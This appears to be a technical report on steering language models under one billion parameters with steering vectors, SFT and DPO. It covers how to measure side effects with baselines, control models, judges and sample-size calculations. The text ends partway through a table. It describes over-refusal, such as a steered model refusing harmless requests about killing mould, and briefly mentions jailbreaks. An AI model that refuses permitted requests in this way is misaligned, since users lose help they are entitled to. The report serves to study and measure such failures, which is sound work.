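# Side effects, over-refusal and overfitting when steering language models under one billion parameters

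## Small language models, the ways to steer them, and the kinds of damage

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and people usually measure its size by how many it has. In this report, "small model" means a language model with fewer than one billion parameters. The largest models have hundreds of times as many.

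Steering a small language model means deliberately changing its behaviour after its original training, usually to make it safer or more helpful. One method alters the numbers inside the network while it runs. The other, fine-tuning, trains the model a little further on chosen examples. Both methods change the behaviour of models below 400 million parameters, but they also cause unwanted changes.

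### Which models are small, and why people bother with them

The one-billion-parameter limit for small language models is a convention that not everyone follows. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a mobile app, sets the limit at 3 billion. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) cites a survey of small models that covers 100 million to 5 billion parameters, and Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, uses the term for models up to 10 billion. A paper with "small language models" in its title may therefore include no models under a billion parameters, so it is worth checking the sizes before using its conclusions.

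Researchers still use older models such as OpenAI's GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters (124M), Meta's OPT-350M and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses Pythia models from 70M to 410M and SmolLM2 at 135M and 360M. Newer models include Google's Gemma 3 270M, Liquid AI's LFM2.5 at 230M and 350M, and Qwen3.5-0.8B.

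Models this small perform much better on some tasks than on others. Willison (2025), a software developer, tried Gemma 3 270M on the day of its release. It could answer questions like the capital of France, but when he asked it about a dozen times to draw a pelican on a bicycle in image code, it never produced more than a blank square. Small models can do better on narrow tasks. According to *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), fine-tuned versions of SmolLM2-360M and Qwen2.5-0.5B rival much larger commercial models that are given no examples at identifying relations between entities in a text. Zhao et al. (2026), in *MobileLLM-R1*, trained a 950M model that scores 15.5 on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 0.6 for an older model with 1.48 billion parameters.

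Small models attract experimenters mainly because they need little memory and time. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a study of Bashkir, reports that GPT-2 at 124M and 355M parameters fitted into GPU memory at full precision with every parameter trainable, while full fine-tuning was impossible on the same hardware above 2.7 billion. Jeong ran all the steering experiments on one consumer graphics card with 12 GB of memory. In *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*, Lacombe and Kenealy (2025) promise fine-tuning experiments that take "hours, not days". Qwen, the Alibaba team behind Qwen3.5-0.8B, recommends that model for prototyping, task-specific fine-tuning and research, citing its size.

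The other attraction of small models is that they can run on a phone or laptop, which keeps the user's text on the device. Phones are no longer limited to models under a billion parameters, however. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that flagship phones now run models of roughly 4 billion parameters, and PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 3.9 GB for an iPhone 17 Pro. Smaller models still save memory, battery and money. At 8-bit precision each parameter takes one byte, so the weights of a 350M model need about 0.35 GB and those of a 7-billion-parameter model about 7 GB, according to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025). Liquid AI's launch post *LFM2.5-350M* (March 2026) reports that the model produces 30 tokens a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer, using 300 MB of memory.

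Steering is used because many of these models reach users with little or no safety training. Pant (2025) notes in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* that small startups and student groups deploy them, sometimes in raw pretrained form.

### Activation steering

Most of these models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the network holds a list of numbers called activations, and every layer reads the list and adds its output to those numbers. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token.

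Activation steering adds one more list, the steering vector, to the residual stream while the model generates text. The weights stay as they were. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, worked out a recipe that later studies took up widely:

1. Write pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question; one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the wanted behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer.
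2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at one chosen layer, at the position of that last letter.
3. Subtract within each pair and average over the *N* pairs. The result is the steering vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

4. During generation, add the vector at that layer, at every token position after the user's prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

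Here *h* is the original activation and *α* is the steering strength. A negative *α* steers in the opposite direction. If a model's activations had only two numbers per token, averaging (3, 1) on refusing answers and (1, 1) on complying ones, the steering vector would be the difference, (2, 0). At a strength of 0.5, an activation of (0, 4) would then become (1, 4).

The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share, such as topic and wording. What remains should represent the behaviour, but it will also include anything else that consistently differs between the prompts. If the wanted answer were always "A", the vector would partly encode the letter A.

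Steering vectors are attractive because they take little compute. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one GPU to compute a vector, compared with ten minutes on two GPUs for fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. They tested every layer and steered at the one with the largest effect.

Steering strengths from different papers are not comparable, so copying "α = 2" from one set-up into another may have no effect or produce gibberish. Panickssery and colleagues multiplied the raw vector by numbers like 1 or 2 and added it at one layer. Jeong shrank each vector to length one, scaled it by the size of the model's activations and added it at every layer, with strengths between 0.005 and 0.05. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used a different scaling again and steered the tokens of both the prompt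 and the reply.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out another limitation, which is that the formula adds the same amount regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. A prompt that the model was about to refuse anyway gets the same push towards refusal as a request for a soup recipe.

### Fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. For prompts *x* and responses *y*, with *π*(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the model gives to a response, training lowers this loss:

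$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A response with a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the loss, and one with a probability of one half adds 0.7, so training concentrates on the responses to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The loss doesn't specify what to avoid, and it doesn't measure how the model responds to prompts outside the steering data (the examples used for steering, by either route). If that data consists entirely of refusals, a model that refuses every request will do very well on it.

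Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one *y<sub>w</sub>* and a dispreferred one *y<sub>l</sub>*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the standard loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

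The expectation 𝔼 is an average over the steering data, *π<sub>θ</sub>* is the model being trained, and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO (normally after a round of SFT). The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The ratio *ρ* is a response's probability under *π<sub>θ</sub>* divided by its probability under *π*<sub>ref</sub>, and the loss falls as this ratio rises for the preferred response relative to the other. The constant *β* sets how strongly the method discourages departures from the reference model.

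Two consequences of the formula matter for side effects. First, the loss can fall while the model becomes less likely to give the response people preferred. At the start both ratios equal one and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and that of the other by 5, the loss drops to 0.51 with *β* = 0.1. The lost probability has moved to responses outside the pair, and the loss does not depend on which ones. Second, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reference model provides the method's only constraint on drift, and it enters the formula only through prompts and responses in the steering data.

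(Pant, whose OPT-350M experiment is one of the few DPO studies at this size, prints a version of the loss with no reference model in it. Anyone reimplementing that work should take the formula from Rafailov and colleagues.)

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older method that DPO simplifies. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and a separate reward model is trained to predict their choices. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to increase the predicted reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

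Developers combine these methods even on the smallest models. Liquid AI's June 2026 launch post, *LFM2.5-230M*, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Anyone who downloads and steers that model is therefore adding to three earlier rounds of fine-tuning, and may undo some of their effects.

### Four kinds of damage

Suppose a 350M-parameter assistant answers household questions on a phone. Its developers steer it to refuse dangerous requests, using a few hundred blunt one-sentence examples. This can go wrong in four ways.

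- *Capability loss* is a fall in knowledge, reasoning or fluency caused by the steering. The assistant used to know how many grams are in a kilogram, and now it says 100.
- *Over-refusal* is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Asked how to kill the mould in a shower, the assistant says that it cannot help with killing.
- *Spillover* is a change in a behaviour that nobody meant to touch. The assistant now agrees with users who insist that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix.
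- *Overfitting to the steering data* means doing well on prompts like the training examples without showing the intended behaviour elsewhere. The assistant refuses "How do I make a bomb?" and answers when a character in a story asks the same thing.

Researchers classify this damage in different ways. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sort side effects into language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability. The first two groups correspond to capability loss, while over-refusal falls under the third. They treat whether steering carries over to new kinds of prompt as a separate matter. Ong and colleagues count any effect of steering one behaviour on another as a side effect, which is close to spillover as defined above.

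The categories also get mixed up in practice. A model that refuses a quiz question scores zero on it, just as it would if it had forgotten the answer, so over-refusal can look like capability loss unless someone reads the replies. Overfitting is the easiest to miss because the obvious test uses more prompts of the same kind, which an overfitted model can still pass. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The model reached high accuracy on held-out questions in that format, but the change did not carry over to open-ended answers.

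### Why small size might matter

There are three separate reasons to suspect that these problems are worse in small models. All three are still hypotheses, because none has been properly tested in models under one billion parameters.

The most popular hypothesis is that a change aimed at one function disturbs more of the others in a small network, because they share fewer parameters. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue along these lines in *EASE* that refusal training harms general performance and that this is a particular problem for small models, though the models they trained had 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. A model's total parameter count can also overstate its capacity. Lacombe and Kenealy count 170 million of Gemma 3 270M's parameters in the table that turns tokens into vectors, which leaves 100 million for the layers. If the hypothesis is right, the same procedure applied across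 one model family should reduce ability more at 0.5 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

The evidence so far does not clearly support that hypothesis. Jeong steered nine models from 124M to 3 billion parameters and found that architecture, rather than size, distinguished the models whose text stayed coherent from those whose text became incoherent. But GPT-2 was the only one of the nine under a billion, so this is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Spillover also occurs in larger models. Ong and colleagues tested pairs of behaviours in models of 4, 7 and 12 billion parameters and found significant effects in between 33% and 50% of the pairs.

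Small models may also be worse at telling similar requests apart. If a model represents "kill a process" and "kill a person" in nearly the same way, steering it to refuse one will also make it more likely to refuse the other. A small model would then be likely to refuse more harmless requests than a large one when both refuse the same share of harmful ones. Shi and colleagues cite earlier findings that small models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safety training), and that some comply with plainly harmful requests. Poor separation of harmful and harmless requests could explain this, but so could limited safety training. However, Jeong measured how distinctly several models represent 20 emotions and found no consistent benefit from size, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model separating them better than a 7-billion-parameter one. This result may not carry over to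 requests, and both models have more than one billion parameters.

The last reason concerns measurement more than fragility. Small models score close to chance on hard tests, so their scores have little room to fall. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. In Liquid AI's figures, four models of about 350M parameters score between 22% and 31%. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%, the same four score between 13% and 20%. Steering could erase any chemistry knowledge such a model has and barely change its GPQA score. A real loss would show on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output, because the four models score between 53% and 77% there. Small models also fail in ways that multiple-choice tests don't measure. *Less Is More* describes them translating the field names of a data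 format into the output language, or producing a valid file with the wrong values.

Most published tests of steering and its side effects use models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and some use much larger ones. Yang and colleagues used models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, and *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) covers models from 7 to 70 billion. Below one billion, the direct evidence on steering comes from scattered experiments, such as Jeong's on GPT-2 and Pant's on OPT-350M, which differ in method, steering data and what they measured.

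## Before steering: baselines, control models and enough test prompts

Before steering a small model, it helps to score the unsteered model, build a control model, set aside test prompts, choose a judge to label the replies, and work out how many prompts and training runs the question requires. Pant's experiment on OPT-350M is a useful example because Pant skipped several of these steps but published enough numbers to show the consequences.

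Pant trained models on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, which pairs each of about 160,000 prompts with a preferred and a rejected response. Pant compared four models: the original, one after SFT, one after DPO, and one after SFT followed by DPO. Each answered the same 50 harmful and 50 ordinary prompts. A reward model of the kind used in RLHF scored every reply, and Pant used cut-offs to turn the scores into percentages.

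| Model | Harmless replies to harmful prompts | Helpful replies to ordinary prompts | Mean score, harmful prompts | Mean score, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42% | 22% | −3.60 | −2.89 |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | −3.52 | −1.32 |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | −3.58 | −2.35 |
| SFT+DPO | 44% | 66% | −3.68 | −1.15 |

According to the abstract, SFT+DPO did best on every metric, but SFT alone has a higher harmlessness rate. Mean scores on harmful prompts barely differ on a scale from about −10 to +3, and SFT+DPO's is slightly worse than the base model's.

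### Score the unsteered model on everything

The baseline should cover every test that the steered model will take later, including tests of things that nobody plans to change. Pant's baseline covered only harmful and ordinary prompts. Nobody can tell from it whether fine-tuning cost the models any knowledge, or whether they started refusing harmless questions that contain a word like "kill". Averaging the two rates into a combined score, as Pant did, doesn't help with this. (The section on harmless requests covers another summary measure, the Useful Safety Rate.)

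The baseline also needs to be run under the same conditions as the later tests. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested models of 8 and 9 billion parameters and found that scores for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Running the baseline and the steered model in one session avoids this variation. Storing every reply allows a second judge to score the same replies later.

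Kaplan also had each model answer every question twice. On a test of self-interested behaviour, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. Repeating this check on a small model takes little compute and gives a rough idea of which differences are small enough to ignore.

The check only works if the model samples its replies. Pant used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a second run should give the same text, though that text may not match what users see. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the sampling temperature (how random the choice of token is) just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being tested. Asking each question several times is safer. In Miller's example, where questions vary evenly in difficulty, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score.

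### Build a control model

A baseline can show that the model changed, but not that the steering data caused the change. Fine-tuning on almost any data alters a model somewhat, and adding an arbitrary vector can too. A control model goes through the same procedure with neutral data or a random vector, and the difference between it and the steered model is the effect to measure. OpenAI's values-targeted GPT-3 study, discussed in a later section, used a control dataset for this reason.

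Kaplan's experiment shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, and made a control model from correct answers to the same questions. The unmodified model refused 87% of harmful requests, the control 79% and the model trained on bad advice 62%. Against the unmodified model, bad advice seems to have cost 25 points of refusal. Against the control, it cost 16. (With only 35 requests in this test, the gap between the unmodified model and the control could be noise.)

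A control can also show which part of the procedure causes the harm. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, which is just above the one-billion-parameter limit, on two ordinary instruction datasets. The model then fulfilled unsafe requests much more often. They also trained it on its own answers to the same questions, and the harm was far smaller. So most of the harm came from the new content rather than the fine-tuning process itself.

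Good controls are feasible below one billion parameters. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), a study of grammar rather than safety, describes fine-tuning GPT-2 (124M) to change how strongly it prefers phrasings like "gave the book to her". Over five training runs, the preference score moved by 0.73 on average in the main condition and by 0.03 in the control.

Pant had no control model, which weakens even the study's clearest result. The base version of OPT-350M was not trained to follow instructions, and some of its replies were empty or irrelevant. Training on almost any dialogue might have taught it to answer and raised its helpfulness score. An easy control would be to run SFT on the dataset's *rejected* responses, which have the same prompts and format. If helpfulness rose nearly as much, most of the gain would have come from learning to hold a conversation. For DPO, the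 equivalent control is to randomly shuffle which response in each pair counts as preferred.

The control has to match the steered model in every other way. Pant's comparison of SFT with DPO does not meet this requirement. The SFT model had two passes through the data with every weight trainable, while the DPO model had one pass using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The difference between the two models could come from the method, the amount of training or the use of LoRA.

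The usual control for activation steering is a random vector. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) uses a sensible version of this control on models of up to 72 billion parameters. It adds random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, at the same layer and strength, and tests them on the same prompts. The study used four random vectors, but more would be better, because a useless steering vector still has a one-in-five chance of beating all four. With nineteen, the chance falls to one in twenty.

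Random vectors sometimes change a model's behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how to steer the language a model writes in, reports that some Qwen models drifted noticeably towards English when given random vectors. A steering vector should therefore outperform random vectors, not just the unsteered model.

### Keep tuning prompts and test prompts apart

Steering involves choices such as the layer, the strength and the number of training steps. People normally try several settings and keep the one that scores best. Its score on the prompts used to choose it is then too high, because it won partly by luck.

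Suppose ten settings all leave harmlessness at its true rate of 42%, and someone scores each on 50 prompts. Each score has a standard deviation of 7 points, so the best of ten independent scores will be about 11 points too high on average. Scores on shared prompts are not independent, so the error would be smaller, but it could still easily exceed Pant's 6-point harmlessness gain.

Kaplan had the same problem and handled it well. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, self-interest showed one of the clearest shifts, a drop of about 18 points. Kaplan chose self-interest because of that result, and therefore wrote new questions for the main experiment, where the drop was 12 points. The first estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from about 7 to 30 points.

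The remedy is to divide the prompts at random before steering, choose all settings on one part, and use the other part only once, for the final test. Paraphrases of the same question should go in the same part. Choosing the judge's settings also counts as tuning. Pant chose the reward-model cut-offs by inspecting sample replies, which is reasonable if those replies don't come from the final test.

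The test prompts also have to represent the behaviour that matters. Pant selected harmful prompts by searching for "kill", "murder" or "rape", so the test largely misses fraud, drugs, self-harm and anything else that people describe in other words. Such a search can also pick up harmless prompts, such as a question about killing weeds or, if it matches parts of words, any prompt containing "skill" or "grape". Reading 50 prompts takes a few minutes and would catch these false matches.

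### Choose a judge, and check it

Pant's study used OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2* as the judge, which suits a small budget because it is free and runs locally. OpenAssistant trained it partly on the same Anthropic data that Pant used for steering. Pant considers this an advantage, because the judge was trained on what people find helpful and harmless in this kind of conversation. But SFT trains the model to write like the preferred responses in that data, and the judge was trained to score such responses highly. A fine-tuned model could therefore score higher by copying their tone and length without becoming more helpful.

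It isn't a very accurate judge either. On held-out pairs from the Anthropic data, it picks the response people preferred 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of its errors may come from the data, since Pant found many pairs in which neither response was clearly better.

The score also combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one number. Pant counted replies scoring −3 or above as harmless and those scoring above −2 as helpful. A polite refusal of a murder request and a rambling but innocent answer could get the same score. Because Pant cut replies off at 50 tokens, about 40 words, the judge would not see harmful text after a long disclaimer.

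The main alternatives for scoring responses are classifiers trained to detect harm or refusal and general language models given written instructions, and their conclusions can differ. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and scored them with one classifier for harmful content and another for compliance. The scores disagreed, so the apparent effect of fine-tuning depended on which classifier they used. Someone who has steered a model to refuse should start with a judge that detects refusal.

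Any judge needs to be checked against human labels. Kaplan took 60 replies covering every test and kind of answer, and two reviewers (Kaplan and an AI assistant) labelled them without seeing the judge's labels. The judge agreed with them on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. For a steered small model, the sample should include replies from both before and after steering, since the judge may be less accurate on one set than the other.

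Labeling errors that are equally common before and after steering make a real effect look smaller, though they don't create a false one. If a judge mislabels 15% of harmful replies and 15% of harmless ones, a true change of 10 points will look like 7, and detecting it will take about twice as many prompts.

### Use at least three labels

Small models often produce text that neither helps with a request nor refuses it. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 models between 124M and 4 billion parameters. Their judges could label a reply harmful, safe or ambiguous, and gibberish and irrelevant text counted as ambiguous. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, GPT-4o labelled 55% of replies ambiguous in a comparison covering 16 of the models, compared with 6% on a set of short, simple prompts.

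A judge with only two labels has to put all this text somewhere. If it looks only for harm, gibberish counts as harmless, and a steering vector that wrecks the model will look like a safety improvement. Here is an invented example with 100 harmful prompts:

| | Comply | Refuse | Incoherent | Harmless, according to a judge that looks only for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 58 | 37 | 5 | 42 |
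| After steering | 40 | 25 | 35 | 60 |

A model's harmlessness score might rise by 18 points even though the model refuses less often than before. Audits have found large gaps between non-harmful answers and genuine refusals. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), only 40% of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi, from models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, were genuine refusals. About half did not address the request because of language problems or simply failed.

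Scoring can also err in the other direction, by counting empty or very short replies as harmful. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, it answered safety questions with single characters, and their harm classifier labeled many of these replies unsafe. In Pant's study, the base model's empty replies tended to get very low scores, which would count them as harmful. Some of the improvement after SFT may therefore have come from the model replying at all.

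Three labels avoid most of this confusion:

- *Comply*: the reply gives at least part of what the prompt asked for.
- *Refuse*: the reply declines in understandable language.
- *Incoherent*: the reply is empty, garbled, endlessly repetitive or unrelated to the prompt.

The same labels work for harmless prompts, where "refuse" indicates over-refusal and "incoherent" suggests capability loss. A model may also change the subject fluently or suggest calling a helpline without refusing, and such replies need a fourth label if they are common. Garbled text can still contain usable instructions, so the judge prompt in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has a separate label for replies that are both incoherent and harmful.

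Another approach is to score coherence separately. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which tests a 14-billion-parameter model, counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold stops incoherent text from counting as misaligned, but the share of incoherent text still needs reporting.

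It is best to report each label as a share of all prompts. Dropping incoherent replies can mislead, because steering may break the model on the very prompts it used to comply with. Shaik and colleagues recalculated their rankings with ambiguous replies counted as harmful, as safe, as something in between, or left out. On HarmBench, a model's rank moved by more than seven places on average across these treatments. If treating incoherent replies in these different ways reverses a steering result, that result doesn't support a conclusion about safety.

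### Work out how many prompts the question needs

With 50 prompts, each reply is worth 2 percentage points, so Pant's 6-point harmlessness gain from SFT comes down to three replies. Treating the two models' results as independent samples, the 95% margin of error for a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* prompts each is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The difference between 42% and 48% has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the true effect of SFT on harmlessness could plausibly be anywhere from a 13-point fall to a 25-point rise. The 34-point helpfulness gain has a margin of 18 points, so it is clearly more than chance.

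Before running a test, the more useful calculation is how many prompts it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size *δ*, at the usual 5% significance level, the number per model is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 42% to 47% takes about 1,550 prompts per model. Halving the change, *δ*, roughly quadruples that number because *δ* is squared. Fifty prompts per model are enough to reliably detect only changes of about 28 points or more. The Anthropic test data has about 8,000 examples, so Pant had plenty of prompts available but limited computing resources.

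Comparing the models prompt by prompt brings the number down. Some prompts are easy to refuse and some are hard, and this affects both models. Looking at the difference on each prompt removes that shared variation, as Miller explains:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The more consistently the two models refuse the same prompts, the larger the covariance and the smaller the noise. Only prompts on which the models differ give information about the change. If steering turns 10% of replies from harmful to harmless and 5% the other way, the net gain is 5 points, and detecting it takes about 460 prompts instead of 1,550. If the figures are 20% and 15%, the net gain is the same, but detecting it takes about 1,090 prompts. A pilot run on the tuning prompts will show which case is closer.

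Pant gave all four models the same prompts, so a paired analysis was possible, but it could not have made the harmlessness result statistically significant. In the best case for SFT, exactly three replies changed and all three improved, but three changes would all go the same way by chance one time in four. The 10-point helpfulness advantage of SFT+DPO over SFT is also uncertain. It amounts to five replies, and even if all the changes went the same way, that would happen by chance one time in sixteen.

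Rewordings of the same question are not independent prompts. Kaplan used six versions of each question but treated them as one unit in the statistics. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make the standard error on a real reading test less than a third of what it should be.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends replacing the standard confidence interval formula with the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one when samples are small. The choice matters most when the measured rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model refuses none of 50 harmless prompts, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7%.

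Comparing several models makes a false positive more likely. Comparing four models in pairs on two measures takes twelve tests. If the tests were independent and the models did not really differ, there would be a 46% chance that at least one result looked significant. The simplest protection is to name the main comparison in advance. For the rest, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free Python library that handles paired tests, sample sizes and corrections for multiple comparisons.

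### Repeat the training

Testing a trained model on more prompts gives a more precise score, but it doesn't show whether training again would produce a similar model. Fine-tuning involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed controls it. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models with five seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

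A spread like that corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. With one steered model and one control, the margin of error would be about 11 points, however many prompts they answered. With five of each, it would be 5 or 6 points. The GPT-2 grammar study had much less variation between its five seeds, so the number of seeds needed depends on the task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that detecting an effect of 6.3 points in a 35-billion-parameter model would take about 11 seeds per condition, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40.

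Small models have an advantage here because five training runs are feasible for a 350M model but may not be for a large one. Pant's study reports one model per method, so the differences between methods include an unknown amount of seed variation. Computing a steering vector involves no training seed, but the vector still depends on which contrasting prompts are used. Recomputing the vector from several random halves of the steering data shows how much that choice matters.

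## Setting the strength of a steering vector without breaking the text

A steering vector that is too weak has no visible effect, and one that is too strong makes the model repeat words or write gibberish. The useful range in between depends on the model, the vector and the layer, so anyone steering a small model has to find it by experiment.

### How a strength sweep works

A strength sweep runs the model on the same prompts at several strengths, starting from zero. The experimenter scores the replies at each strength for the target behaviour and for text quality, then plots both scores against strength. This counts as tuning, so it should use the tuning prompts, not the test prompts.

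In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) steered eleven models towards concepts such as joy, evil and sycophancy at a range of strengths. Four of the models had fewer than a billion parameters: a one-layer model with 9 million, two sizes of GPT-2 with 120 million and 770 million, and Qwen3-0.6B. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts and used a larger model to judge whether the concept was present. As strength increased, the share of replies showing the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then rising steeply and levelling off.

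For text quality, they measured how well the steered models predicted a million tokens of ordinary web text. The loss here is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual token. Close to zero strength, the loss rose with the square of the strength:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(\alpha) \approx c\,\alpha^2$$

The constant *c* depends on the model, the vector and the text. Training has already brought the model close to its lowest loss on such text, so weak steering raises the loss very little, but doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase. Because any strength raises the loss somewhat, it is best to use no more than the behaviour requires.

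At very large strengths the loss stops rising, because the output no longer depends on the prompt. Transformers rescale their activations before using them, which keeps the direction but discards most of the information about length. In the earlier two-number example, adding the vector (2, 0) at a strength of 0.5 turned (0, 4) into (1, 4). A strength of 20 would turn (0, 4) into (40, 4), and an activation of (0, −4) from another prompt into (40, −4). These are nearly identical after rescaling, so the model gives high probability to the same few tokens whatever the user asked. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models very strongly towards joy, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

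The judge in these experiments counted any word related to the concept as success, even in text that made no sense. When Gemma 3 1B was steered toward evil, the judge also accepted words like "cold" and "sad", which produced a false peak at low strengths. A stricter prompt with examples of near misses removed most of that peak. Qwen3-0.6B-Base gave unreliable labels as a judge, while larger instruction-tuned judges broadly agreed with each other.

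After a coarse sweep, a binary search can find a more exact strength. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses one to compare steering methods at equal text quality. Otherwise, one method can look more effective than another just because someone ran it at a higher strength. The search tests the middle of the range, continues in the upper half if the text is more coherent than a chosen target or the lower half if it is less, and repeats. This assumes that coherence falls steadily as strength rises, so it helps to check the coarse sweep for this first.

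### Emotion steering in GPT-2

In one test, Jeong used a vector to push GPT-2 (124M) from aggressive text towards calm text at five strengths from 0.005 to 0.05, and scored the emotion in the output with a separate classifier. As the strength rose from 0.01 to 0.02, the classifier's probability for anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041 and its probability for joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527. The classifier has no label for calm, which may be why joy rose. Perplexity was 29.8 at a strength of 0.005 and 52.1 at 0.05, but Jeong still considered the text coherent.

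At a strength of 0.02, steering adds a vector at every layer, with a length equal to 2% of the activation norm (the length of the model's activation vector). GPT-2 has 12 layers and the residual stream carries each addition forward, so the additions sum to roughly 24% of the norm, before later layers damp or amplify them. At 0.05, the total is about 60%. Someone who copied the 0.02 but steered at only one layer would add a twelfth as much and might wrongly conclude that the vector doesn't work.

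The sharp change between 0.01 and 0.02 may not carry over to other prompts. Jeong used greedy decoding, so a slight shift in probabilities can change one early word and, with it, the rest of the text. The sweep also covered only one scenario. Across all nine models and several emotions, the classifier detected a shift in the expected direction in 37 of 40 comparisons, so the vectors generally worked. The exact strength at which behaviour changes is less certain, and a sweep over a few hundred prompts would probably show a more gradual curve.

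### Why perplexity can improve as the text breaks

Jeong sorted the nine models into three groups by how they behaved at high steering strength. Some kept producing coherent text with the new emotion, which Jeong calls surgical steering. Others got stuck repeating words, and the rest produced incoherent text.

| Model | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 | Ratio | Text at high strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
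| GPT-2 (124M) | 29.8 | 52.1 | 1.7 | Coherent |
| Gemma-2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 | Coherent |
| Gemma-2 2B, instruct | 47.5 | 41.4 | 0.9 | Coherent |
| Gemma-3 1B, base | 39.8 | 25.1 | 0.6 | Repetitive |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruct | 60.5 | 19.6 | 0.3 | Repetitive |
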